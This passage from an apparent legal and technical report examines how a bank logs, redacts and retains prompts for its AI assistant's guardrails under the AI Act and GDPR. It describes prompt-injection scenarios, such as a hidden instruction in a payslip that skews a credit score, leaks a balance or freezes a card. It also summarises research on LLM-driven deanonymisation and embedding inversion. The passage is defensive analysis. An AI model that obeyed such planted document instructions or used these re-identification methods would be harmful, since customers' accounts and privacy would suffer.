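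The member states agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they want to leave the definition formally unchanged and have the EDPB give technical and legal advice on pseudonymisation. They would allow AI training on personal data under legitimate interest, even without pseudonymisation, but people would keep their right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council.

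Businesses have largely welcomed the Commission's plans, according to Rudl, while trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights groups have opposed them. Technology companies had long complained that national authorities disagreed about when companies could train AI on personal data. noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation that Max Schrems founded, objected that the new definition would let companies escape the GDPR and that AI would receive special privileges. In a separate opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS also urged legislators to reject the new definition.

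For guardrails, the dispute about legitimate interest may matter less than the proposed exception to Article 9. The EDPB already accepts that companies can use legitimate interest for AI training if they pass the three-step test, and the Council's version would keep Article 6 as the basis. The Article 9 exception would address a problem that current law leaves unsolved, which is that a filter can process health data its operator never sought. Even that exception would do little for a self-harm classifier, because its operator could hardly claim to have tried to avoid health data.

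## Logging duties and data minimisation

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which will give the bank a firmer legal ground than legitimate interest for some of its records. This duty will cover the credit variant from 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for existing systems applies, but it doesn't cover the general assistant. The Act's wording requires much less than storing every prompt for six months, which would conflict directly with data minimisation.

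### What Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require

Article 12 tells providers what to build. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, so an employee's notes on odd cases are not enough. The system must be able to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
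- post-market monitoring, in which the provider reviews experience from real use to see whether anything needs fixing
- the deployer's own monitoring of how the system operates

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the system's automatically generated logs (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise.

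Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the smaller lender runs the credit variant on the bank's servers and can't access the logs, it has nothing to keep. If it receives its own copy, both companies must keep one, and the applicants' data are stored twice. The bank should decide between these arrangements before it licenses the system. Where relevant, the system's instructions for use must explain how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Deployers must use these instructions when carrying out a data protection impact assessment, so a vague sentence about "comprehensive logging" would leave the lender unable to assess the risk.

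Financial institutions have to keep the logs as part of the records they maintain under financial services law. Banks keep many of those records for years, so a bank that includes complete prompts in its logs could store them far longer than anyone intended.

Article 18 sets a ten-year period, but for technical documentation, not logs. The results of tests with artificial prompts can go into that documentation.

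### Whether an "event" includes the prompt

The Act has a separate term, "input data", which Article 3 defines as the data on the basis of which a system produces an output. A prompt fits that definition. Article 12 uses the term only in its third paragraph, on remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Even for this intrusive technology, the minimum requirement is to log only the input data "for which the search has led to a match". If "events" already included all input data, that requirement would be unnecessary.

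Some compliance guides treat the logging list for biometric systems as the minimum for every high-risk system. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company page still marked as unfinished, does this. The European Commission's *Recital 71*, the recital behind Article 12, does not support that reading. It says technical documentation should describe the algorithms, data, training and testing, but for logs it mentions only the automatic recording of events.

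The best argument for keeping prompts comes from the purposes of logging in Article 12. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends an inference log, which records each time the model produces a result. This log can help identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. With a language model, the cause is often the exact wording of the input. Suppose a sentence hidden in a payslip lowers an applicant's credit score. A log entry that reads "10:15, document scan, no attack found" shows when the filter failed but omits the wording needed to understand why.

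The investigator needs the payslip, but the guardrail's log doesn't have to contain it. The bank presumably already keeps a copy in the loan file, and the log can refer to that. The same goes for anything the applicant typed that affected the score, since the bank needs it to explain its decision. Article 12 gives little reason to keep the rest of the conversation, such as questions about fees.

Article 12 of the AI Act probably requires logs detailed enough to trace what the system did, which may include text for some events. It doesn't require a copy of every prompt. No court has interpreted the article yet, and a supervisor could interpret it more broadly for systems whose behaviour depends heavily on wording.

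A bank can create a retention problem for itself by mixing the two kinds of record. Article 19 refers to the logs described in Article 12, while Article 26(6) refers more loosely to "the logs automatically generated" by the system. If the credit variant automatically writes full prompts into its event log, a cautious lawyer could conclude that the six-month minimum applies to the prompts too, which would make it hard for the bank to delete them after 30 days. Keeping text in a separate store, with its own purpose and deletion date, avoids most of this problem.

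### Article 2(7) and the GDPR

The AI Omnibus amended Article 2(7), which leaves the GDPR in force, but changed little of substance. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, compares the old and new texts and shows that both make exceptions only for bias detection and supervised test environments, not for logging. The list of amendments that the Future of Life Institute reproduces contains no changes to the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

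Once the logging duty applies, the bank can use legal obligation as its GDPR basis for the credit variant's event log, but the GDPR's principles still apply to data that a company must collect by law. For each field in the log, the bank should be able to name the purpose it serves under Article 12 of the AI Act. The bank can easily do this for a time, a filter version and a verdict, but usually not for an applicant's full message, so it needs a separate justification for keeping the message.

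It is less clear when data protection law "provides otherwise" and shortens the six-month period. The GDPR contains no fixed periods, only the principle of storage limitation. It seems risky for a company to rely on this principle to delete its event log after three months, even if nobody uses the log any more, because the AI Act's monitoring purposes last as long as the system is in use and the legislators evidently considered six months a reasonable minimum. A specific prohibition, such as the one on processing health data, is a much stronger basis for an exception.

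### The two versions of the assistant

| | General assistant | Credit variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act logging duty | None | From 2 December 2027, unless the exemption applies |
| Minimum retention under the AI Act | None | Six months for the event log |
| Maximum retention | As long as the purpose requires | As long as the purpose requires, but not below the minimum |
| Likely ground for the event log | Legitimate interest, or DORA for unusual activity | Legal obligation |
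| Likely ground for keeping prompt text | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest in most cases |

For the general assistant, the bank may delete verdicts after 90 days if it no longer needs them. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but this is accurate only for high-risk systems. A bank that applied the minimum to every chatbot would keep some data without the legal duty that justifies keeping it.

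If the bank launched the credit variant today, it would have to rely on legitimate interest for the event log until Article 12 applies.

Combining the general assistant and the loan assistant would greatly expand the log. If scoring made the whole general assistant high-risk, even one entry per prompt would produce about nine million entries in six months. A separate loan assistant handling 1,000 messages a day would produce 180,000 over the same period. Keeping the products apart is a form of data minimisation, provided they are genuinely separable.

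### Advice from the CNIL and the standards bodies

The most concrete figures come from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, whose logging recommendation sets a retention period of six months to one year. IAPP's *CNIL releases draft recommendation on retention of traceability data* reports that the draft made exceptions, such as for legal obligations. The draft also advised organisations to analyse their logs and set up a process for handling alerts.

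The bank could keep its event log for six to twelve months and satisfy both the CNIL's recommendation and the AI Act. But the recommendation mainly covers logs of actions on computer systems, such as who opened which record, so it doesn't follow that keeping everything customers write for a year is acceptable.

A 2026 CNIL recommendation is closer to guardrails because it covers web filters, which check employees' internet traffic for threats. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, it recommends the same six to twelve months for logs and calls for a specific justification for keeping them longer. It also treats content differently once the filter detects a malicious payload, much as a guardrail operator might distinguish flagged from unflagged prompts. But an employee visiting websites at work probably reveals less than a customer explaining why she can't pay her mortgage.

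Two technical standards will address what a log should contain. One, the draft European standard EN 18229-1, sets logging requirements for high-risk systems. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. For the bank, a new classifier would be an internal change and a wave of attacks an external one. The draft also requires providers to use risk management to identify the appropriate events to log. This supports reading Article 12 as requiring only selected events to be logged, since a provider that had to record everything wouldn't need to choose.

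The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for help with the details. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), a preview of the international draft, gives a voting period from November 2025 to February 2026. That text has since become a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It, too, is meant for use with a risk management system. European adoption is under way, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. The Official Journal has cited neither standard yet.

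### The missing joint guidelines

The EDPB and the European Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, but apparently had not published even a draft by early December 2026. In November 2025, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* (Andrews, 2025) reported that they should be ready by early 2026. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS expected them "later this year".

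*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that draft joint guidelines on the two laws would be released for consultation within months, without waiting for the legislators. In June, *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reported that a draft "could come soon" and a final version by the end of the year. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), an overview of the two laws updated on 28 October, covers traceability and security but doesn't mention joint guidelines.

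The planned guidelines on the interplay between the AI Act and the GDPR may not settle how much of a prompt belongs in a log. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a conference presentation by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, lists the planned topics as transparency, risk assessment, accountability, bias detection and AI decision-making. Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, has said that the guidelines will include concrete examples, so one of them might involve logs.

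### What the bank loses by keeping less

An invented calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 daily prompts are attacks, that the filter detects 90% of attacks, and that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts:

| Prompts per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 attacks | 45 | 5 |
| 49,950 harmless prompts | About 500 | About 49,450 |

If the bank keeps only the text of flagged prompts, and for 30 days, it holds about 16,350 prompts at any time. If it keeps every prompt for 180 days, it holds nine million, or 550 times as many. Discarding unflagged text reduces the total by a factor of about 92, and the shorter period reduces it by a further factor of six.

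About 92% of the prompts in the smaller store are still false alarms. If reviewers checked every flag within two days, deleted the false alarms and kept confirmed attacks for the full 30 days, the store would shrink to about 2,350 prompts. At half a minute per prompt, however, this would take four and a half hours a day, and reviewers would read 500 harmless messages daily that nobody might otherwise have opened.

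A more accurate filter reduces the number of stored prompts more than faster deletion does. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and detection stayed the same, the 30-day store would hold 2,850 prompts. Cutting retention from 30 days to ten, with the false alarm rate still at 1%, would leave 5,450. Raising the filter's threshold is a poor way to reduce false alarms because the filter would miss more attacks.

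The smaller store would omit the five attacks a day that the filter misses, so after 180 days the bank would have no record of the wording of 900 attacks. The full archive would contain all 900, though nobody would know which of the nine million prompts they were. The archive is mainly useful when the bank learns of a new trick, because it can then search six months of prompts for earlier uses and find the customers affected.

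For an assistant with only two tools, the event log can help the bank detect some attacks without the text of the prompts. An attack that froze a stranger's card would leave a record of the tool call, and the bank could find it by checking calls against the list of people entitled to make them. This check would miss an attack that made the assistant give an applicant false advice, because no tool was involved.

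### Random samples, near misses and short buffers

Reviewers could look for missed attacks by reading a random 0.5% of unflagged prompts, about 247 a day, which should catch one missed attack every 40 days on average. They would read nearly 10,000 prompts, and spend more than 80 hours, for each attack found. They would also have more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing in any given 40 days. If the number of missed attacks doubled, the bank would struggle to tell the change from luck. Measuring how often the filter fails takes far less work with artificial attacks.

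The filter's scores can make the search more efficient, because missed attacks may often score just below the threshold. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged prompts contain three of the day's five missed attacks. If reviewers read 247 of those prompts instead, they would find about three attacks every four days, or 30 times as many for the same effort.

The gain depends entirely on that assumption. If an attacker has learned to write prompts that look harmless, those prompts will score low and never enter the sample, so the bank should probably still read a few prompts at random. Near misses are also likely to include a disproportionate share of messages about illness or fraud, and of messages from people writing in a second language, so reviewers would read those customers' messages more often than others'.

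A short full-text buffer keeps everything for a few days and then deletes it automatically. Staff can open the buffer only when they have a reason. With a seven-day buffer, the bank holds 350,000 prompts, including 35 missed attacks. The bank can still find the prompt if a customer complains after four days that a stranger froze her card, but not if she complains after three weeks.

| Text the bank keeps | Prompts held at any time | Missed attacks among them |
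| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything for 180 days | 9,000,000 | 900 |
| Everything for 7 days | 350,000 | 35 |
| Flagged prompts for 30 days | 16,350 | 0 |
| Flagged prompts and a random sample, both for 30 days | About 23,800 | Fewer than 1 |
| Flagged prompts and a near-threshold sample, both for 30 days | About 23,800 | About 22 |

The buffer is more useful combined with verdicts. If an attacker tries three times and the filter has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that it catches none is one in a thousand, or somewhat higher in practice. The bank can therefore usually tell from the verdicts which account to investigate, but it still lacks the prompt that worked. With even a 24-hour buffer, it can copy that account's recent messages before they disappear. If it copies them only after several flags, or after an employee confirms an attack, a single false alarm won't preserve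 a whole private conversation.

A buffer is still the harder option to justify under the GDPR. On these figures, 99.9% of the prompts in it are harmless, and some mention illness or other people. Buffers also tend to grow as people find reasons to extend them, and Digi's forgotten test database shows the risk of relying on someone to remember to delete data. The bank should base the buffer's length on its own incidents. If it usually discovers attacks within two days, caution alone doesn't justify keeping prompts for seven. For the general assistant, keeping flagged text, a near-threshold sample and a buffer of a day or two seems defensible, but a six-month archive of everything does not.

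### Which conflicts are real

The AI Act doesn't require storing full prompts, so its supposed conflict with data minimisation under the GDPR is mostly a misreading. The six-month minimum retention period causes little trouble if the event log contains only times, versions, verdicts and actions. The Act's logging articles don't apply to the general assistant, so they create no conflict there.

To find missed attacks, the bank has to keep or read messages from people who did nothing wrong, and it can't know in advance which ones will matter. Better drafting of the AI Act wouldn't solve this problem, because the GDPR itself requires both security and minimisation. The bank therefore has to decide how many missed attacks it will accept in return for storing less data. It should record the figures behind that decision, including the harm a missed attack could cause.

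A narrower conflict arises when an event is itself sensitive. The credit variant's guardrail might, for example, flag an applicant's message under a self-harm category. A harmful reply to someone in distress is a risk to health, so the flag is arguably an event that Article 12 covers, and the bank would have to keep it for six months. But if the flag is linked to an account, it is probably health data, which the bank can't keep on security grounds alone. Explicit consent is less reliable here than for the general assistant, because an applicant who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. If the bank kept only a daily count of such flags, it could see a sudden rise but couldn't reconstruct what happened to a particular applicant. The words "unless provided otherwise" matter most in cases like this, and neither the courts nor the EDPB have yet explained how broadly they apply.

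## Recording less: redaction, pseudonyms, sampling and aggregation

Even if the bank deletes most prompts within days, it still holds thousands of messages that name people and months of verdicts linked to accounts. It can make these records less revealing by removing names, replacing account numbers with tokens, keeping only a sample, or combining many conversations into totals. Each method removes something an investigator may need later. The bank can change the text just before writing it to the log, so the filter can still read the original message.

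### Redacting one message

Redaction replaces the parts of a text that identify someone. Suppose the customer's full message reads:

> This is Jana Novak. I've been off sick with depression since March, when I stopped teaching music at the school in Sandhaven. My ex-husband Piotr still has a card for our joint account 4417 0032. Please freeze it and ring me on 0555 014 220.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, describe a procedure that would handle this message in three passes:

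| Pass | How it works | What it finds here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known customer | Searches for the name of whoever is logged in | Jana Novak |
| Pattern rules | Search for characters in a fixed arrangement | The account and phone numbers |
| Entity recogniser | A trained model picks out names from their context | Piotr, and Sandhaven if the bank wants places removed |

The software then gives each distinct value its own placeholder, and the log reads:

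> This is PERSON_1. I've been off sick with depression since March, when I stopped teaching music at the school in PLACE_1. My ex-husband PERSON_2 still has a card for our joint account ACCOUNT_1. Please freeze it and ring me on PHONE_1.

Because the placeholders are numbered, a reviewer can still see that the customer wants to freeze somebody else's card. But the text still mentions the depression and the music teaching, so anyone who worked at the school would probably know who wrote it.

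Pattern rules aren't enough on their own. Yashwant and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 invented English résumés containing 900 personal details. Without the recogniser, it found 88.9% of the details but missed all 100 names of the applicants' references. The system didn't have those names in advance, and it wouldn't have Piotr's either. With the recogniser, it found all 900 details, and the fastest version took about 13 milliseconds per résumé. That perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work on bank messages, because every résumé had the same layout and the references' names came from a list of five.

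### Error rates, and languages other than English

Detectors do much worse on harder tests. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines patterns with a recogniser, found only 7% of the most sensitive items, which include health, religion, political party and date of birth. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. Tools like Presidio mainly look for names and numbers, so a bank that relies on one should expect words like "depression" to stay in the log. The language models may do worse on real messages, because invented texts tend to state such facts clearly.

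People also write identifiers in non-standard ways, such as a phone number partly in words. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could still identify the person described in a text after redaction. The model succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, or enough other details to narrow the search to fewer than five people in the United States. On English texts redacted with Presidio, it succeeded in 41% of cases when the identifiers were in standard form and 77% when they weren't.

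For a European bank, the results in other languages matter more. On a smaller set of texts with standard identifiers, Krčo and colleagues found that the success rate after redaction by Presidio was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish. After redaction by GPT-4.1, it was 24% and 26%. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared Presidio with a free redaction model from OpenAI. The scores below are for customer support messages and run from 0 to 1, combining the share of items found with the share of flagged items that were correct.

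| Language | Presidio | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| French | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| German | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.37 | 0.65 |

OpenAI's model was good at finding email addresses but much weaker on people's names. In English financial documents it found only 49% of the personal details. It caught account numbers but missed descriptions of employers and benefits, which customers in financial difficulty are likely to mention. Uppala trained another model on 100 labelled examples per language, which raised the German score to 0.83. The bank could write and label a few hundred invented messages in each of its languages, though it would have to check the result on realistic text.

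Smaller languages have fewer ready-made tools. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 combinations of language and country, including Polish, Dutch, Swedish and Finnish. Recognisers found 36% of the personal details, GPT-4o found 44%, and GPT-4o combined with country-specific patterns found about 60%. The comparison puts the recognisers at a disadvantage because they covered only a few broad categories, while the test covered more than 300.

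Redaction also protects some people better than others. OpenAI (2026) warns in its model card that its filter may miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that Presidio and a similar tool often mistook place names like "East David" for people. If 2,000 of the bank's daily messages name someone other than the customer, and the recogniser misses 5% of those names, 100 names a day will reach the log. Many will probably belong to people from minorities, so the bank should include those groups' names in its tests.

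Redactors can also remove too much, which makes incidents harder to investigate. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that on legal and medical texts, only about a quarter of the passages OpenAI's filter marked exactly matched a real identifier. Even a correct redaction can destroy evidence. If an instruction hidden in a payslip tells the assistant to send the account balance to an email address, a redactor would remove that address, which may be the investigator's best lead.

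### Identifying people from what redaction leaves

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave a language model with web search the 24 interviews in which scientists appeared to discuss published work. The model linked six of them to specific publications. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was only a courtesy.

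In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 members of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. They summarised each member's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked an AI agent to find the person. It correctly identified 226 of them, for $1 to $4 each. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. However, people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are easier to identify than most.

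*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how much redaction helps. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and selected 143 in which at least one of 12 model set-ups could identify the person. Masking names with Presidio reduced the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still found the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. The masking had changed less than half a percent of the characters, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned alongside a project and a time period.

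Newer models need fewer clues. On the masked interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) succeeded 27% of the time with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) succeeded 79% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. A log that was fairly safe when the bank wrote it may therefore be much less safe if someone steals it later.

An outsider would probably identify fewer bank customers, because most have less of a public profile than scientists or people who answer questions on Reddit, and a message about a card is shorter than an interview. An employee is a greater risk, since the bank's own records can narrow the search to a few customers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested a similar situation, in which the reader of an anonymised scientific paper already suspects a few possible authors. Language models picked the right one 42% of the time, compared with 11% for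 human researchers. The bank should assume that redacted messages usually fail the legal test for anonymity.

A language model can also rewrite the risky phrases instead of masking names. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tried this on 53 real interviews that an earlier attack had identified. Depending on the attacking model, 26 to 40 remained identifiable after Presidio, but at most seven after the best rewriting method. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information that mattered to researchers, compared with 96% for Presidio. The loss is probably greater for a guardrail, because an attack may depend on a single odd phrase that rewriting removes. Rewriting suits messages that the bank keeps as examples of what customers ask, but not attacks it wants to reproduce.

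### Pseudonyms and the monthly key

A pseudonym lets the bank's analysts see which verdicts belong to the same account without learning whose account it is.

The simplest pseudonym is a plain hash of the customer's email address, but anyone who has the address can compute the same hash. Criminals already have lists of leaked email addresses, and a single graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second with common algorithms, so someone who steals the log can hash a billion known addresses within minutes and look for matches. Adding the same extra text to every address before hashing doesn't help if the thief finds that text in the software.

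A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a long secret number. The usual method is called HMAC, and the bank would compute

token = HMAC(key, user ID)

for each log entry. HMAC applies an ordinary hash twice and mixes in the key both times. With a random key of 256 bits, a thief who knows every user ID still can't compute a single token. The protection depends on keeping the key away from the log. If analysts can submit any user ID to the key service and get a token back, they can look up a neighbour as easily as an attacker.

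The bank can also change the key each month. A customer might appear as "9f3c" in every March entry and "b027" in every April entry, so nobody can follow her from one month to the next using tokens alone. Once the bank destroys the March key, it can't recompute her March token, although it may still be able to match an entry to her through the time of a card freeze.

Monthly keys also give persistent attackers a new token every month, so an alarm that counts flags per token can miss them. Suppose the bank raises an alarm when one token receives 30 flags within 60 days, and an attacker triggers one flag a day from 16 January to 15 March 2027. The alarm would go off on 14 February if the key were permanent. Monthly keys split the flags across three tokens, with 16, 28 and 15 flags, so the alarm never goes off.

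The bank can fix most of this by keeping each old key for another 60 days. When the filter flags a message, the logging service can then use the user ID to compute that user's tokens for earlier months and add up the flags. Analysts still see only tokens. In the credit variant, the bank has to keep the event log for at least six months. It would be sensible to keep the keys for as long, because a log that nobody can connect to an applicant may not serve the AI Act's monitoring purposes. Keeping old keys doesn't help against an attacker who opens a new account for each attempt. To link those accounts, the bank would need to record something like a device number, which would also reveal more about every other customer.

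### Embeddings

The embeddings that a filter compares with new messages look like meaningless lists of numbers, but attackers can often recover the words.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to improve the guess. The second model computes the embedding of the guess, compares it with the original embedding and adjusts the wording, up to five times. The attacker must be able to send texts to the same embedding service but doesn't need access to the original text.

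They tested this on sentences of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short question to a bank:

| Embedding model | General prompts recovered exactly | Health prompts recovered exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTR-base (free to download) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

These figures don't count differences in capital letters as errors. Health prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", so the result doesn't show that medical text is always easier. An earlier attack from 2023 recovered 92% of short texts exactly in its most successful test, under different conditions. Many of the failed attempts also came close in meaning, which could be enough for a thief to learn that a customer has depression.

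Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. Newer methods need even less preparation, and *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that one from 2026 needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, as long as the attacker can query the embedding model.

The bank should therefore protect and delete embeddings as it would the prompts. It can also store only the embeddings of attacks, because those are all a similarity check needs to compare new messages against. The filter can compute the embedding of an ordinary message, compare it and discard it.

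### Sampling

Keeping only a random sample of messages reduces the number of people whose words the bank stores, but it does not protect the people in the sample. At a rate of 0.5%, the bank would keep about 250 of its 50,000 daily messages. The customers who depend most on the assistant would be the most likely to be sampled. A customer who sends 20 messages a year would have a 9.5% chance of having at least one kept (1 − 0.995^20), while one who sends 200 would have a 63% chance.

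The bank should make the random choice when each message arrives, so that it never writes the unsampled 99.5% to disk. If it stores everything and draws a sample at the end of the month, it has still held the full collection. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, lists "indiscriminate collection and storage of personal data" as the risk to manage under data minimisation.

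Sampling single messages breaks up conversations, which hides attacks that build up over several turns. The bank could instead keep everything from one account in 200, choosing accounts by the first digits of their tokens. Reviewers would then see whole conversations but would also learn a great deal about a few customers. Changing the key every month also changes the selection, so the same people don't stay under observation for years. Either kind of sample helps estimate how often the filter errs, but it misses most individual attacks.

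### Summaries of many conversations

A company can learn what people do with its chatbot without keeping individual messages. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system for this. A language model first summarises each conversation in a sentence, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries into clusters and removes clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Another model describes each remaining cluster, and a final one checks the descriptions for personal information, scoring them from 1 to 5. At the bank, the result might be "340 customers asked about a card held by a former partner".

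Anthropic measured privacy after each step on 5,000 conversations and reported that private information fell to "undetectable levels". This is good evidence that the design protects privacy in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it protects against someone who deliberately tries to extract information. The design also has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Anthropic explained that such guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text descriptions.

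An attacker could get around a minimum cluster size. If a cluster needs 50 accounts, the attacker could open 49 and send messages that closely resemble what a particular customer is likely to have written. Her conversation would then appear in a cluster large enough to publish, and the description might include a detail only she had mentioned. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tests Clio's design against planted conversations of this kind. *CanaryBench* (2026) also tests what leaks into cluster summaries. The bank could run a simple version itself by planting invented conversations containing a unique made-up name and searching the published descriptions for it.

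*Urania* (2025) describes a system with the same purpose that adds the missing guarantee, end-to-end differential privacy. The paper compares the system's results with those of a simplified Clio to see how much the guarantee reduces their usefulness.

All these systems remove small clusters because those could expose someone, so they also remove new attacks used by only one or two people. Better privacy protection can't fix this. The bank could use such summaries to learn what confuses its customers, but it would need another way to find intruders.

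### Adding noise to a count

Suppose the bank wants to use differential privacy to publish how many customers triggered the prompt injection filter in a month. It counts each customer at most once, however many flags they caused, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most one. It then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of this noise is 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy setting the bank chooses.

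A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. The typical error (the standard deviation) is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. With that ε, if the true count is 900, the published figure will almost always lie between 895 and 905.

In return, one person's presence can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7 at ε = 1. At that setting, someone who is 50% sure that a certain customer triggered the filter can become at most 73% sure after seeing the published count, even if they know about everyone else in the data.

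This also protects against subtraction, as in the earlier example where two reports with 12 and 11 self-harm flags could expose one customer. If the bank counts customers instead of flags and adds separate noise with ε = 1 to each figure, the difference has a typical error of 2, so a gap of one is weak evidence about any particular customer.

The protection weakens with every release because the values of ε add up. Someone who appears in both reports has a total ε of 2. If the bank published a count every day for 30 days and wanted a total ε of 1, each day's ε would be only 1/30, and the typical error would be about 42. That much noise would make a daily count of 45 attackers useless, while a single monthly count would still be accurate. The limit of one per customer also keeps the noise down. If one person could add 200 flags to the total, the noise would have to be 200 times as large.

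The method works less well on text. Li and colleagues tested a tool that adds noise to a text word by word. At its strictest setting, no attacker identified any of the 53 interviewees, but the text lost all the information that the researchers were measuring.

### What an investigator can still do

| What the bank keeps | What an investigator can do with it | What the investigator can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
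| Redacted text | Read how an attack worked | Recover an address or name that was part of it |
| Rewritten text | See roughly what the customer wanted | Reproduce the attack |
| Verdicts with keyed tokens | Count attempts per account, and find a known customer's entries with the key | Read the messages |
| Embeddings of attacks | Find new messages that resemble an old attack | Read the attack without inverting the embedding |
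| A random sample | Estimate how often the filter errs | Find a particular message, in most cases |
| Cluster summaries | Notice a new request that many people make | Notice an attack by one person |
| Noisy counts | Compare months or regions | Trace anything to an account |

Suppose a customer discovers in June that the assistant froze her card in April without being asked. Noisy counts and cluster summaries would not help her. If the logs use keyed tokens and the April key is still available, an investigator can find her entries. The investigator can then see that the filter allowed a document she uploaded and that the assistant froze the card a few seconds after reading it, which is enough to confirm what happened and correct it.

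To learn why it happened, the investigator needs the document's wording. The bank probably no longer has it, since the filter never flagged the document, but the customer may still have the file. If she is willing to send it, the bank can reproduce the attack and add its embedding to the filter's list. The bank can also look for other victims by searching the April entries for card freezes that closely followed an upload.

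## Where the guardrail runs and who keeps the prompts

The bank can redact its own log and delete it on time, but other companies may still hold copies of the messages. The customer's message about her depression goes to the company that runs the model, and perhaps to another that sells the filter. Where the guardrail runs affects how many companies receive her message, and each company's terms set how long it keeps the message.

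### Four places to check a message

| Where the check happens | Who receives the text for checking | Who can read it | How long it stays | Contract terms the bank needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the customer's phone | Nobody else | The customer | While the app holds it in memory | A promise from the software supplier that the filter sends nothing home |
| On the bank's own server | The bank, and its hosting company if it rents the server | Bank staff with access | Milliseconds, plus whatever the bank logs | A processing agreement with the hosting company |
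| In a vendor's cloud | The vendor and its subcontractors | Vendor staff, if the vendor stores text | From milliseconds to months, depending on the contract | No storage or training by default, a fixed region, approval of subcontractors |
| In the model provider's abuse monitoring | The model provider, or the cloud company that runs the model | Authorised reviewers, mostly for flagged text | Often 30 days, and longer for some flagged text | Limits on review and storage, and notice before the terms change |

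The provider of a hosted model monitors its use whichever other filter the bank chooses, so the bank could avoid this monitoring only by running the model itself. DORA, the EU law on IT risk in finance, requires the bank's contract with every outside supplier to name the regions or countries where the supplier processes and stores data, and to require the supplier to give notice before changing them.

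### A filter on the customer's phone

The bank could put a small classifier in its app to check messages before they leave the phone. If the app warned the customer that she was about to send her account number, she could delete it before any other company received it.

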